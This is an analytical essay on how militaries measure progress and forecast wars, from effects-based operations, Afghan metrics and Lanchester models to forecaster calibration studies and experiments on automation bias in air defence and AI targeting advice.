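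In August 2008 General James Mattis, the head of US Joint Forces Command, told his staff to stop using effects-based operations in training and doctrine. In *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he argued that the method required unattainable knowledge of the enemy and was meant to produce predictions that the enemy's free will made impossible. He also argued that it encouraged headquarters to demand more information and to micromanage, and that its vocabulary confused the officers who had to carry out the orders. His main example was Israel's 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon, where postwar reviews had named the method as one cause of the Israeli army's poor performance. He kept the analysis of nodes for targeting "closed systems" such as power grids and railways, where planners could measure the effects.

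Supporters replied that Mattis had attacked a distorted version of the concept. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argued that the original did not require perfect intelligence or inhibit initiative in battle. Airmen quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Improvisation Won't Do It* said the method made planners define the outcome they wanted and consider what it would take to achieve it. They thought this could have helped prevent the disaster in Iraq after 2003, when the American plan covered the invasion but not its aftermath.

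The airmen were right that planners should define the outcome first, and Mattis wanted clear aims too. The Israeli case is also weak evidence against the method, because it is a single war and its failure had several causes. But blaming staffs for misapplying the method is a poor defence of it, because a method that trained staffs keep misapplying is unreliable in practice, even if its inventors used it well.

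### Spending, training and attacks in Afghanistan

In Afghanistan the United States tried to build a government and an army that could survive without foreign troops. Success at this is much harder to verify than the destruction of a tank. In 2008 Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) to audit the reconstruction, which eventually cost about $145 billion. In *What We Need to Learn* (2021), SIGAR concluded that agencies had often judged programmes by money spent and tasks completed, without checking whether the programmes had achieved their purpose. Officials were also under pressure to spend quickly.

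The military's ratings of Afghan units had a similar weakness. SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) found that the ratings relied heavily on numbers of people, equipment and training courses, and overstated what units could do. When auditors asked to visit a top-rated police district in Baghlan province, they learned that insurgents had overrun it. Units that reached the top rating could also lose their foreign mentors, which gave them a reason not to improve. The coalition later renamed the top rating from "independent" to "independent with advisors", and congressional auditors reported in 2012 that changes to the definition explained part of the rise in top-rated units.

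In early 2013 the coalition had to correct one of its main published signs of progress. It had reported that enemy attacks fell by 7% in 2012. After the Associated Press asked about the figure, officials said they had left some reports from Afghan units out of the database and that attacks had not fallen. Such an omission matters more as local forces take over the fighting. Suppose there are 100 attacks in each of two years, and Afghan units working alone report none of them in the first year and seven in the second. A database without their reports will show a 7% fall. The Pentagon said the correction did not change its view of the war. This could mean officials had better evidence, or that the number had never influenced their view. The coalition soon stopped publishing attack totals, arguing that they were a poor measure of progress.

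The command later stopped assessing which side controlled each district as well. The share of districts under government control or influence had fallen from 72% in late 2015 to 54% in October 2018. Commanders told SIGAR in 2019 that the assessments were of limited use for making decisions. They had a reasonable case, since the ratings involved a lot of judgement and a near-empty district counted as much as a crowded one. By population, the government's share in October 2018 was about 64%. But the command could have published the population figure and explained its limits. Ending the series deprived outsiders of a way to check official claims while the government's share of districts was falling.

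Even the number of Afghan soldiers and police was disputed. Commanders could collect the pay of "ghost soldiers", who had died, deserted or never existed. In 2019 the coalition began to count only people whose identities it had verified in a new payroll system, and reported strength was about 40,000 lower than a year earlier. Officials attributed most of the fall to the new method. By April 2021 the official total was back to about 300,000. After the government collapsed that August, a former finance minister, Khalid Payenda, said that most of those people had not existed. His estimate is hard to verify, and he had reasons to blame others. Even a perfect payroll would not have shown how many soldiers would fight once American support ended, and most forecasts of Kabul's survival misjudged this too.

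### Written assessments

Ben Connable, a RAND researcher and former Marine intelligence officer, argued in *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012) that better data would not fix such problems. Drawing on Vietnam and Afghanistan, he argued that the meaning of a number in a counterinsurgency depends on where it comes from. A battalion may know whether a fall in attacks in its own valley is good news, but that knowledge is lost when a distant headquarters adds the valley's count to the others.

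Connable's alternative is a layered written assessment. Each battalion describes its own area and uses whatever numbers make sense there. The brigade, the regional command and the headquarters for the whole war then add their own assessments in turn. The original reports stay attached, so a general who doubts the summary can read what the battalion wrote.

Written reports also tend towards optimism. Michael Flynn, who had been the coalition's intelligence chief in Afghanistan, told SIGAR interviewers that commanders arrived with a mission and, when they left, all said they had accomplished it. Officers are describing their own work, and vague prose is harder to disprove than a count. Four successive commanders could call a district "fragile but improving" and no one could show which of them was wrong. The error in the reported 7% fall in attacks was easier to find because attacks were defined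 and recorded in a database.

Layering deals with part of this objection. If a brigade removes a battalion's doubts from its summary, a reader can find the omission by comparing the two texts. Layering does not help if the battalion's own assessment was too optimistic. Commanders could reduce that risk by requiring every written assessment to include a few predictions that somebody else can check. A battalion that reports growing confidence in the government might predict that the district governor, who now commutes from the provincial capital, will be living in the district by spring.

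## Forecasts compared with outcomes

A forecast that a district governor will move in by spring is easy to check once spring comes. Larger forecasts are harder to judge, because wars are rare and forecasters seldom attach a probability to what they expect. A general who gives an attack a 70% chance of success and then loses may have misjudged the odds or just been unlucky. Researchers can avoid this problem by scoring thousands of judgements together, but the best-known forecasts, some of which came from formulas, are single cases that went badly.

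### Equations for battle

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon. Each side loses weapons at a rate proportional to the number of enemy weapons still firing. If the two sides have A and B weapons, and one weapon on each side destroys enemy weapons at the rates a and b, then:

dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA

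Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives the square law, where A₀ and B₀ are the starting numbers:

a(A₀² − A²) = b(B₀² − B²)

Suppose 1,000 tanks fight 600 equally effective ones until the smaller force is destroyed. The larger force still has √(1,000² − 600²) = 800 tanks, so it has lost 200. To fight to a draw, the smaller force would need tanks about 2.8 times as effective.

This result assumes that neither side retreats. Suppose the larger army retreats after losing 50 tanks, or 5%. By then the smaller army has lost about 88, or 15%. If its crews keep fighting despite those losses, they win even though they were outnumbered five to three. A forecaster has to estimate separately what losses would make each side retreat, because this can't be worked out from the number of tanks.

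Trevor Dupuy, an American colonel, tried to account for morale mathematically in his quantified judgement model. He scored each side's weapons for lethality, added up the scores, and multiplied the total by factors for circumstances such as terrain, prepared positions and surprise, and by another factor for the relative quality of the troops. In a hypothetical case, an attacker has 1,000 points and a defender 600. Prepared positions multiply the defender's score by 1.5, to 900, so the model still predicts that the attacker will win. If the defending troops are also 20% more effective, the defender's score rises to 1,080 and the model predicts that the defender will win. Dupuy gave German troops roughly this average advantage over the Western Allies in the Second World War.

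Dupuy estimated troop quality by running the model on past battles and attributing the remaining error to the soldiers. This method is reasonable if the same armies fight again soon. For an army that has not fought in years, the forecaster must guess troop quality, and that guess may determine the prediction.

### American casualties in 1991

Before the ground war against Iraq, several forecasters published estimates of American casualties, counting both killed and wounded. The Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group often critical of the Pentagon, expected about 45,000, including 10,000 dead. Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used an attrition model to estimate roughly 3,000 to 16,000. Dupuy's estimates varied with the plan of attack and reached several thousand for a major ground offensive. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist, expected fewer than 1,000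 because he judged the Iraqi army weak in mobile warfare.

About 600 Americans were killed or wounded in action. Of the 148 who died, about 35 were killed by friendly fire. Even the low end of Epstein's range was about five times too high. Mearsheimer's success is some evidence for informed judgement, though one good forecast could be luck, and the worst of these forecasts did not come from an attrition model. A high estimate can also be sensible for some purposes, such as ordering hospital beds, where an officer should prepare for more casualties than are likely.

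In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle argued that coalition losses in the 1991 Gulf War were low because American technology was combined with Iraqi mistakes. Most accounts credited one or the other. Biddle argued that neither was enough alone, since some Marine units with older tanks also lost very few people, and some Iraqi units, especially in the Republican Guard, stood and fought. Iraqi crews often piled sand in front of their tanks instead of digging them in, which marked their positions without stopping a shell. They also posted too few sentries forward to warn of an attack. American crews with thermal sights could exploit these mistakes from long range, before the Iraqis could see them.

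A formula that multiplies a score for weapons by a score for skill can underestimate their combined effect. If better weapons alone would halve losses, and an unskilled enemy alone would also halve them, the formula predicts a quarter of the usual losses. In Biddle's account, actual losses were much lower because good sights help far more against an enemy who has not taken cover. Biddle supported this with computer simulations of the tank battle of 73 Easting. American losses rose sharply when the simulated Iraqis avoided their mistakes, and also when the Americans lost their technical advantages.

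The re-runs also rely on a model, and Biddle already knew the result of the war when he proposed his explanation. If his explanation is right, though, adjusting the old formulas to fit the 1991 war would be dangerous, because they would then predict very low losses even against an enemy that digs in properly.

### Misreading an enemy's intentions

The KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer model in the 1970s to compare Soviet and American strength. Its name, VRYAN, was a Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The model combined 40,000 weighted items of data, reportedly chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept the data up to date, and the Politburo, the Soviet leadership, reportedly received monthly results.

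The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100. KGB experts considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 and preferred 70. They believed the country would be dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

That score may have been a fair measure of economic and technical decline, but the KGB misinterpreted it. Its analysts assumed that the United States might attack once it was far enough ahead, and they could not test that assumption with figures on budgets and currency reserves. The Americans had held a much larger nuclear advantage in the 1950s without attacking, which was evidence against the assumption.

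Soviet intelligence went on alert in 1981, and its officers abroad began looking for signs that the United States was preparing for war. In November 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, Soviet commanders put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. A later CIA study (1997) found that the Soviet fear was probably genuine, although some Western observers had dismissed it as propaganda. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board had reached the same view in *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), after reviewing hundreds of documents and conducting more than 75 interviews.

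The computer model probably strengthened a fear that Soviet leaders already had, but nobody has established by how much. They were also worried about new American missiles in Europe and hostile speeches from Washington. The Board knew of no military plans tied to the model's scores. It suspected that the Politburo liked having a numerical answer because most of its members had trained as engineers.

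American analysts, who had no such model, were overconfident in the opposite direction. In May and August 1984 they told the president they strongly believed that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The Board thought the evidence had never justified such certainty. It wanted analysts to set out each plausible interpretation, with its probability and the consequences of wrongly rejecting it. For example, if there was an 80% chance that the Soviet alarm was propaganda and a 20% chance that it was real, it would still have been sensible to make military exercises less threatening, because dismissing real alarm could have led to nuclear war.

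Israel's military intelligence made an even more damaging error in October 1973, despite having good counts of enemy troops and equipment. For weeks its officers watched Egypt and Syria mass troops, guns and bridging equipment near the front lines. Its head, Eli Zeira, still rated war as improbable the day before both countries attacked. Zeira and the senior analysts assumed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption "the Concept".

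The Concept came from good sources and had once been true, but in late 1972 President Anwar Sadat decided to fight a limited war without those weapons. In the spring of 1973, when Egypt seemed to be preparing for war and Israel took expensive precautions, Zeira correctly called the threat a false alarm. Before the attack in October, the analysts explained Egypt's build-up as an exercise. A simple rule that sounded the alarm when enough troops gathered at the canal would probably have done better that month, though it would have been wrong in the spring.

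### Kabul and Kyiv

American forecasts went wrong twice within seven months, in opposite directions.

| | Kabul, August 2021 | Kyiv, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | The Afghan government would last for months after the American withdrawal | The city could fall within 72 hours |
| Numbers that seemed to support it | About 300,000 Afghan soldiers and police against perhaps 75,000 Taliban | 900,000 active Russian troops against 209,000 Ukrainian, with even larger advantages in aircraft |
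| Result | The Taliban took Kabul before the withdrawal was complete | Russian forces left the area around Kyiv after about five weeks |

President Joe Biden cited Afghan troop numbers in July 2021, although inspectors had long doubted the payroll records behind them. The soldiers who did exist had lost the American air power and intelligence they relied on, and the Honolulu Star-Advertiser describes them as giving up many cities without a fight. A soldier who expects the neighbouring garrison to surrender has little reason to keep fighting. Each surrender therefore makes the next more likely, and an army can collapse in days even if most of its soldiers would have fought if their comrades had. A forecast that assumes steady losses will not predict such a sudden collapse.

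The 72-hour figure for Kyiv came from General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, who told lawmakers in closed briefings that the city could fall within that time. According to Fox News' *Gen. Milley says Kyiv could fall within 72 hours*, he also said that an invasion could kill 15,000 Ukrainian and 4,000 Russian troops. The forecast about Kyiv is almost impossible to score because "could" does not specify a probability. If Milley meant a 20% chance, Kyiv's survival does not show that he was wrong.

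In *The Russia-Ukraine War* (2024), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Eliot Cohen and Phillips O'Brien examined 181 publications by outside experts from before the invasion. They found that the experts had greatly overestimated Russia, dismissed Ukraine's chances and expressed unusual certainty about both. Many experts started from the *Military Balance*, a yearly count of each country's troops and equipment. They had also studied the Russian army for years while paying almost no attention to Ukraine's.

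In a foreword excerpted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), the military historian Hew Strachan writes that British officers who had trained Ukrainian troops knew a good deal about how well those troops could fight. Their superiors filed the officers' reports as diplomacy and never used them to judge Ukraine's readiness. Strachan also criticises the rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers, which may be a distortion of Lanchester's calculations. Forecasters who used national totals credited Russia with more than four times as many troops as Ukraine, but Russia assembled only about 175,000 on the border, fewer than Ukraine's 209,000 active troops. This does not prove that the invasion had to fail, because an attacker can concentrate its forces at chosen points. Still, a more careful count would have given analysts reason for doubt even before they considered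 morale.

Some forecasters replied that they had almost been right. Russian airborne troops attacked Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, on the first day, and with a little more luck they might have opened the way into the capital. Cohen and O'Brien answer that Ukraine could also have had better luck. They argue more convincingly that forecasters who defended themselves by saying war is unpredictable should have sounded less certain beforehand.

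Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, had already disputed earlier versions of Cohen and O'Brien's criticism. She argues that specialists were far from agreed that Russia would win quickly, and that politicians and commentators ignored the many who had warned since 2014 against exaggerating Russian power. The two sides disagree partly because Cohen and O'Brien looked mainly at think tanks and the press, while Renz includes university researchers and the defence institutes of several European countries. Renz also points out that morale, leadership and corruption change over time and matter more in some wars than in others, so an analyst can know that they are important without knowing how to measure them.

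Other critics defend parts of the forecasts. Christopher Dougherty argued in War on the Rocks that the estimates were based on the assumption that Russian commanders would follow their own doctrine, but the commanders instead sent small units forward without support. Peter Rutland notes in *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (The National Interest, 2024) that Russia occupied as much as 27% of Ukraine and still held 18%. The experts who expected large Russian gains were therefore partly right.

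Misjudging Ukraine's will to fight was only part of the error. Avril Haines, then the director of national intelligence, told senators that her agencies had foreseen that Vladimir Putin was underestimating Ukrainian resistance, but had done less well at predicting the Russian army's own problems. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, first admitted to judging will to fight poorly. The Washington Examiner's *US officials concede errors on 'will to fight' in Afghanistan and Ukraine* reports that two months later he said the agencies had assessed Ukraine's capacity to fight from the "correlation of forces" and had never reported a lack of will. His defence shows how easily analysts can use a count of forces in place of a forecast of the result.

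### Assessing will to fight

In 2018, a RAND team led by Ben Connable, the advocate of layered written assessments, published a study that tried to make will to fight easier to understand. The team defined it as the disposition and decision to fight, act or persevere when needed, and identified 29 main factors and 61 subsidiary ones. They range from a soldier's own motives, through the unit's cohesion and leadership, to support from the state and society. An analyst judges how strong each factor is for a particular unit, which produces a structured profile rather than a probability that the unit will hold.

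The team also reviewed military war games and simulations and found that most gave will to fight little or no role. When the researchers added it to a simulation of infantry combat, the outcomes changed, sometimes substantially. This doesn't show that analysts can correctly rate a real unit's will to fight.

Used as a checklist, the method would probably have helped in both recent cases. It would have led analysts to ask whether Afghan soldiers trusted their government and could manage without foreign support, and whether Ukrainians thought their country worth dying for. Turning the answers into a formula would be much harder. Fitting weights to 29 factors would require 435 to 580 comparable battles, by Dawes's rule of thumb of 15 to 20 past cases per input. Nobody can say how much the ratings improve on an informed guess until someone records them before battles and checks them against the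 outcomes.

### Scoring thousands of judgements

Famous failures are weak evidence of how often officials are right. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Most were students at colleges for senior officers and officials. They made 63,130 estimates of the chance that a given statement was true, such as "NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined."

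The officials were poorly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence was a poor match for how often the statements were true. Statements they rated 90% likely were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Expressing their confidence in words did not help, since statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

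Friedman measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. An official who says 90% scores 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false, while someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.280, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25. The officials could tell likelier statements from less likely ones, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit of that knowledge.

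Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, found almost the opposite when they scored 1,514 forecasts from the 2005 to 2011 reports of a Canadian government unit that covered the Middle East and Africa.

| | Friedman | Mandel and Barnes |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,894 officials | 15 intelligence analysts |
| Judgements | 63,130 survey answers, mostly about current facts | 1,514 forecasts from real reports |
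| Average Brier score | 0.280 | 0.074 |
| Typical error | Too much confidence | Too little confidence |

The Canadian analysts put 94% of their forecasts on the correct side of 50%. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points on a typical measure, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. They were no worse at distinguishing what would happen from what would not when forecasting more important matters.

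The two groups did very different work. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions in one sitting, many probably outside their specialities. Friedman says the results measure intuition, not considered professional judgement. The Canadians wrote about regions they knew, consulted colleagues and had to defend each forecast to a manager. They also chose what to forecast and how to word it. One of their examples gave a one-in-ten chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. A forecaster can be right about many such questions by expecting little to change.

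Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. Giving those cases partial credit raised the Brier score only to 0.090. Separately, adding forecasts that used vague words such as "might", and treating each as a 50% chance, raised it to 0.097. Both scores are still good. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), a follow-up study of 2,013 forecasts expressed in words, again found good calibration and too little confidence. It found no support for the idea that easy topics were the main reason.

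Neither record shows how well anyone can predict a war like Ukraine's. A unit that is right 94% of the time still gets about 90 of 1,514 forecasts wrong, and one of those could matter more than all the rest. Results from other collections of forecasts are mixed. Friedman cites a study of 199 American judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, which were overconfident at first but improved over the years. Statistical models sometimes do better than people on political questions. In the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, the better models beat even the best experts. Those models had many past cases to learn from, which a forecaster of the next war lacks.

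Some of the miscalibration is easy to correct. Friedman showed a randomly selected group of officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the other officials (lower is better), almost entirely because they gave less extreme answers. One survey cannot show whether the improvement lasts.

The Canadian forecasts needed the opposite correction. Mandel and Barnes moved each probability further from 50%, so that 75% became 90% and 90% became 100%, and the typical error fell from about 13 points to 5. They fitted and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it might work less well on new ones. The same correction would turn claims by Friedman's officials that were true 57% of the time into statements of complete certainty. An agency therefore has to score its own past forecasts to know which way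 to adjust new ones.

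## Experiments and accident reports on people who use automated advice

Even well-calibrated advice is useful only if people follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. American crews failed to do this in two air defence accidents. In 1988 sailors misread accurate data from their own ship, and in 2003 missile crews accepted a computer's false classification.

### The Vincennes, 1988

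On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian fighter jets used the same airfield, and the airliner's route led straight towards the ship. Seven minutes after take-off, the *Vincennes* shot it down and killed all 290 people on board.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) traces the misidentification of the airliner to the first moments of the flight. A sailor checking the aircraft's identification signal aimed the equipment at the area around the airfield. The equipment did not follow the airliner as it moved, and it picked up a military code, possibly from another aircraft. Intelligence had linked the code to Iran's F-14 fighters, so the sailor reported the aircraft as an F-14. One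 officer suggested that it might be an airliner, but nobody else questioned the identification.

The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, another sailor reported that it was descending, although it was climbing. Twenty to 30 seconds after that report, Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. He had had less than five minutes to consider the threat. The investigators found that the ship's Aegis system had recorded accurate sensor data, and they could not explain the altitude error. Three other people in the control room also believed the aircraft was descending, but may not have reached that conclusion independently.

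Some researchers cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected this output. The official record contradicts them. In his endorsement of the investigation, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that Aegis was "never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". The crew misread a correct altitude and believed a misleading code from the ship's own equipment, but they had no correct identification to reject.

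Crowe argued that neither error was critical, because without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile". The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he had first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its normal air corridor, while the investigation found that it was climbing and inside the corridor, so he was not a neutral judge. His argument about the label is still plausible, since an unknown aircraft was closing at five or six miles a minute. His argument about the altitude error is weaker, because he conceded that the error could have confirmed a decision the captain was already forming. He recommended redesigning the displays to help with rapid decisions, and examining a way to show on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

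### The Patriots, 2003

Patriot batteries protected coalition troops from Iraqi missiles during the 2003 invasion. In March, a battery's software classified a returning British Tornado as a radar-seeking missile, and the battery's crew shot it down, killing both airmen. Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar mistakenly tracked an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the radar. On 2 April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

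The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18% of the Patriots' engagements. This fits the count from Fox News, which reported nine Iraqi missiles apparently shot down along with the two aircraft, or two out of 11. Software that is rarely wrong can still produce such a rate. If friendly aircraft pass Patriot radars 20,000 times and the software mistakes one pass in 10,000 for a missile, it will report two false missiles. With only nine real missiles in the war, the false ones make up 18% of the total.

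A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. It also blamed poor identification equipment and the lack of a way to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. The identification problem was "not exactly a surprise", according to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

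The operators would have needed different skills to take on a larger role. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill in keeping track of aircraft. The philosophical paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* adds that operators followed the automated classification even though they had noticed that some displays were wrong. That looks like automation bias, but the crews were also following established practice, which favoured the automatic settings, and they could have been killed if they hesitated over a real missile.

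Telling crews to trust computers less might have saved the two aircraft that Patriot batteries shot down in 2003, but it would have done little to help the sailor on the USS Vincennes who misread an altitude in 1988. Accident reports also leave out the times when crews correctly overruled or obeyed a machine, because those decisions don't lead to inquiries. Experiments can count every decision, whether right or wrong.

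### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest such experiment on a military task. It tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and some features partly or completely hidden.

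After each first answer, participants received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, except in about a ninth of the rounds, when they received no advice. They could then keep their answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct. They also varied whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in training.

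The main result is that the chance of switching after AI advice varied with people's background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with a quiz and questions about familiarity and experience. The estimated chance was 20% among people with the least background, 25% among those with somewhat more, and 16% among those with the most. Their explanation is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little overestimate both it and their own understanding, and people who know a lot recognise its limits.

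The curve shows who listened to AI, but any conclusion about who made mistakes is an inference, because switching includes changing a wrong answer to a right one. The top end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 participants got both quiz questions completely right.

Another difficulty is that most participants could barely do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, when guessing would produce 2.5. Someone who is guessing should accept help from a well-tested adviser, but the experiment made the advice wrong about half the time, however the adviser was described, so nobody could improve by trusting it. The design is therefore better suited to finding out what makes people change their minds than to judging how much they should.

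### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited all 529 students in a compulsory international relations course, offered a little course credit, and got 236 complete responses. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

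The researchers measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could check the suggestion against the visible features. They counted switching to a wrong suggestion as automation bias and failing to follow a right one as algorithm aversion.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
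| "Rejected" right advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Followed wrong advice, adjusted estimate for rounds with wrong advice only | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% range for the adjusted estimate | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate the danger of a wrong suggestion, because the rounds they cover include those in which the suggestion was right. The adjusted estimates exclude those rounds and control for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and performance in practice. They are about twice as high and are a better guide to what happens when software makes a mistake. By either measure, wrong advice misled the cadets less than half as often as it misled the public. The real gap may be larger, because the cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and so probably had more correct first answers that wrong advice could change.

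The figures for rejecting right advice are much harder to interpret. The researchers coded 229 rounds as rejections of right advice, which is almost nine in ten if about half of the cadets' 516 rounds came with right advice. Yet because the cadets' first answers were usually right, right advice would usually have matched them. A cadet who answers "friendly", receives the suggestion "friendly" and keeps the answer has not rejected anything, but the count appears to include such cases. The count therefore gives little support to the paper's conclusion that both groups were much more likely to dismiss good advice than to accept bad advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's own first answer.

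Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, but say they cannot prove it. In their analysis, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens any explanation based on knowledge of AI. The cadets were also volunteers from a selective academy, and the public had answered three years earlier, in 2022. Kahn and colleagues reply that the aircraft task has not changed since then and that most people's understanding of AI has not changed much either. But chatbots came into everyday use in those years, and their confident wrong answers could have made anyone more careful.

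The participants were students in their early twenties, so the experiment does not show how a brigade commander with 20 years' service would behave. Participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers, so the experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the software gave no alert.

### What officers say and what they approve

In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko, a professor at the US Army War College, studied officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, who were more senior. The officers read descriptions of an AI technology in a large war and rated their trust in it. Each description combined nine randomly chosen features, such as the technology's precision, its purpose and the number of civilians killed. Lushenko compared the ratings to estimate how much each feature affected trust.

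On a scale from 0 to 1, trust was 0.31 lower at the highest number of civilian deaths than at the lowest. Full autonomy reduced trust by 0.09 compared with partial human control. Raising precision from moderate to the maximum increased trust by 0.11, and international regulation increased it by about 0.1 compared with no regulation. It made no clear difference whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology.

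These officers were quite critical, but the experiment measured attitudes towards described systems, and Lushenko notes that it did not reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a crisis. The description also told officers how precise the system was, whereas in a war they would have to work that out themselves or believe the manufacturer. Trust in this sense is also different from a judgement of accuracy, since an officer might distrust a system that would kill a thousand civilians even if it had predicted those deaths perfectly.

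An Israeli experiment, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), came closer to real targeting. It tested 2,015 military personnel with a replica of an actual AI targeting system, according to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if many civilians were at risk. The researchers found no automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

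The study is strong evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine. It does not establish that they reject a machine's advice too often, because that depends on whether the strikes were justified. If the intelligence was poor, the participants who hesitated when the advice came from software were right, and those who approved the same strike on an officer's advice trusted people too much.

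In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian officer cadets short films of a stranger approaching friendly troops and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no detectable difference to the cadets' decisions.

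The published estimates for the sharper footage imply that the cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger carried a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger carried a camera, so they often shot people who posed no threat. Correct labels did not measurably reduce these mistakes. Dobos and colleagues had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, which may have led the cadets to ignore them. The sample was also small, and the estimates are consistent with labels having raised or lowered the share of correct decisions by around ten percentage points.

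Average rates of following advice can also hide differences that depend on whom the advice concerns. In three experiments on government decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*) found that participants overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed advice that matched ethnic stereotypes. An officer who is generally sceptical of software might likewise accept its warning about a village the unit already distrusts.

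### Training, explanations and checks

Training is the most popular remedy, and the West Point results are encouraging, but they do not come from a test of training. A proper test would randomly assign some officers to a course on the software's errors and compare them with the rest months later. Training can also narrow what people notice, as it did for the Patriot crews, whose training had prepared them for missiles but not for friendly aircraft.

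Telling people how far to trust a system seems to affect how much some of them rely on it. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate in the experiment, so the cadets gained nothing by following it more often. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged confidence, which it would be in the field if the description were true. A statement of how far to trust a system is useful only if someone has checked it against the system's results.

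Explanations have had mixed results. In the Israeli experiment, more detailed information removed the gap between approval of human and machine advice. Whether that was an improvement depends on which strikes people then approved, because a persuasive explanation can accompany a wrong target. Romeo and Conti warn in a 2025 review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

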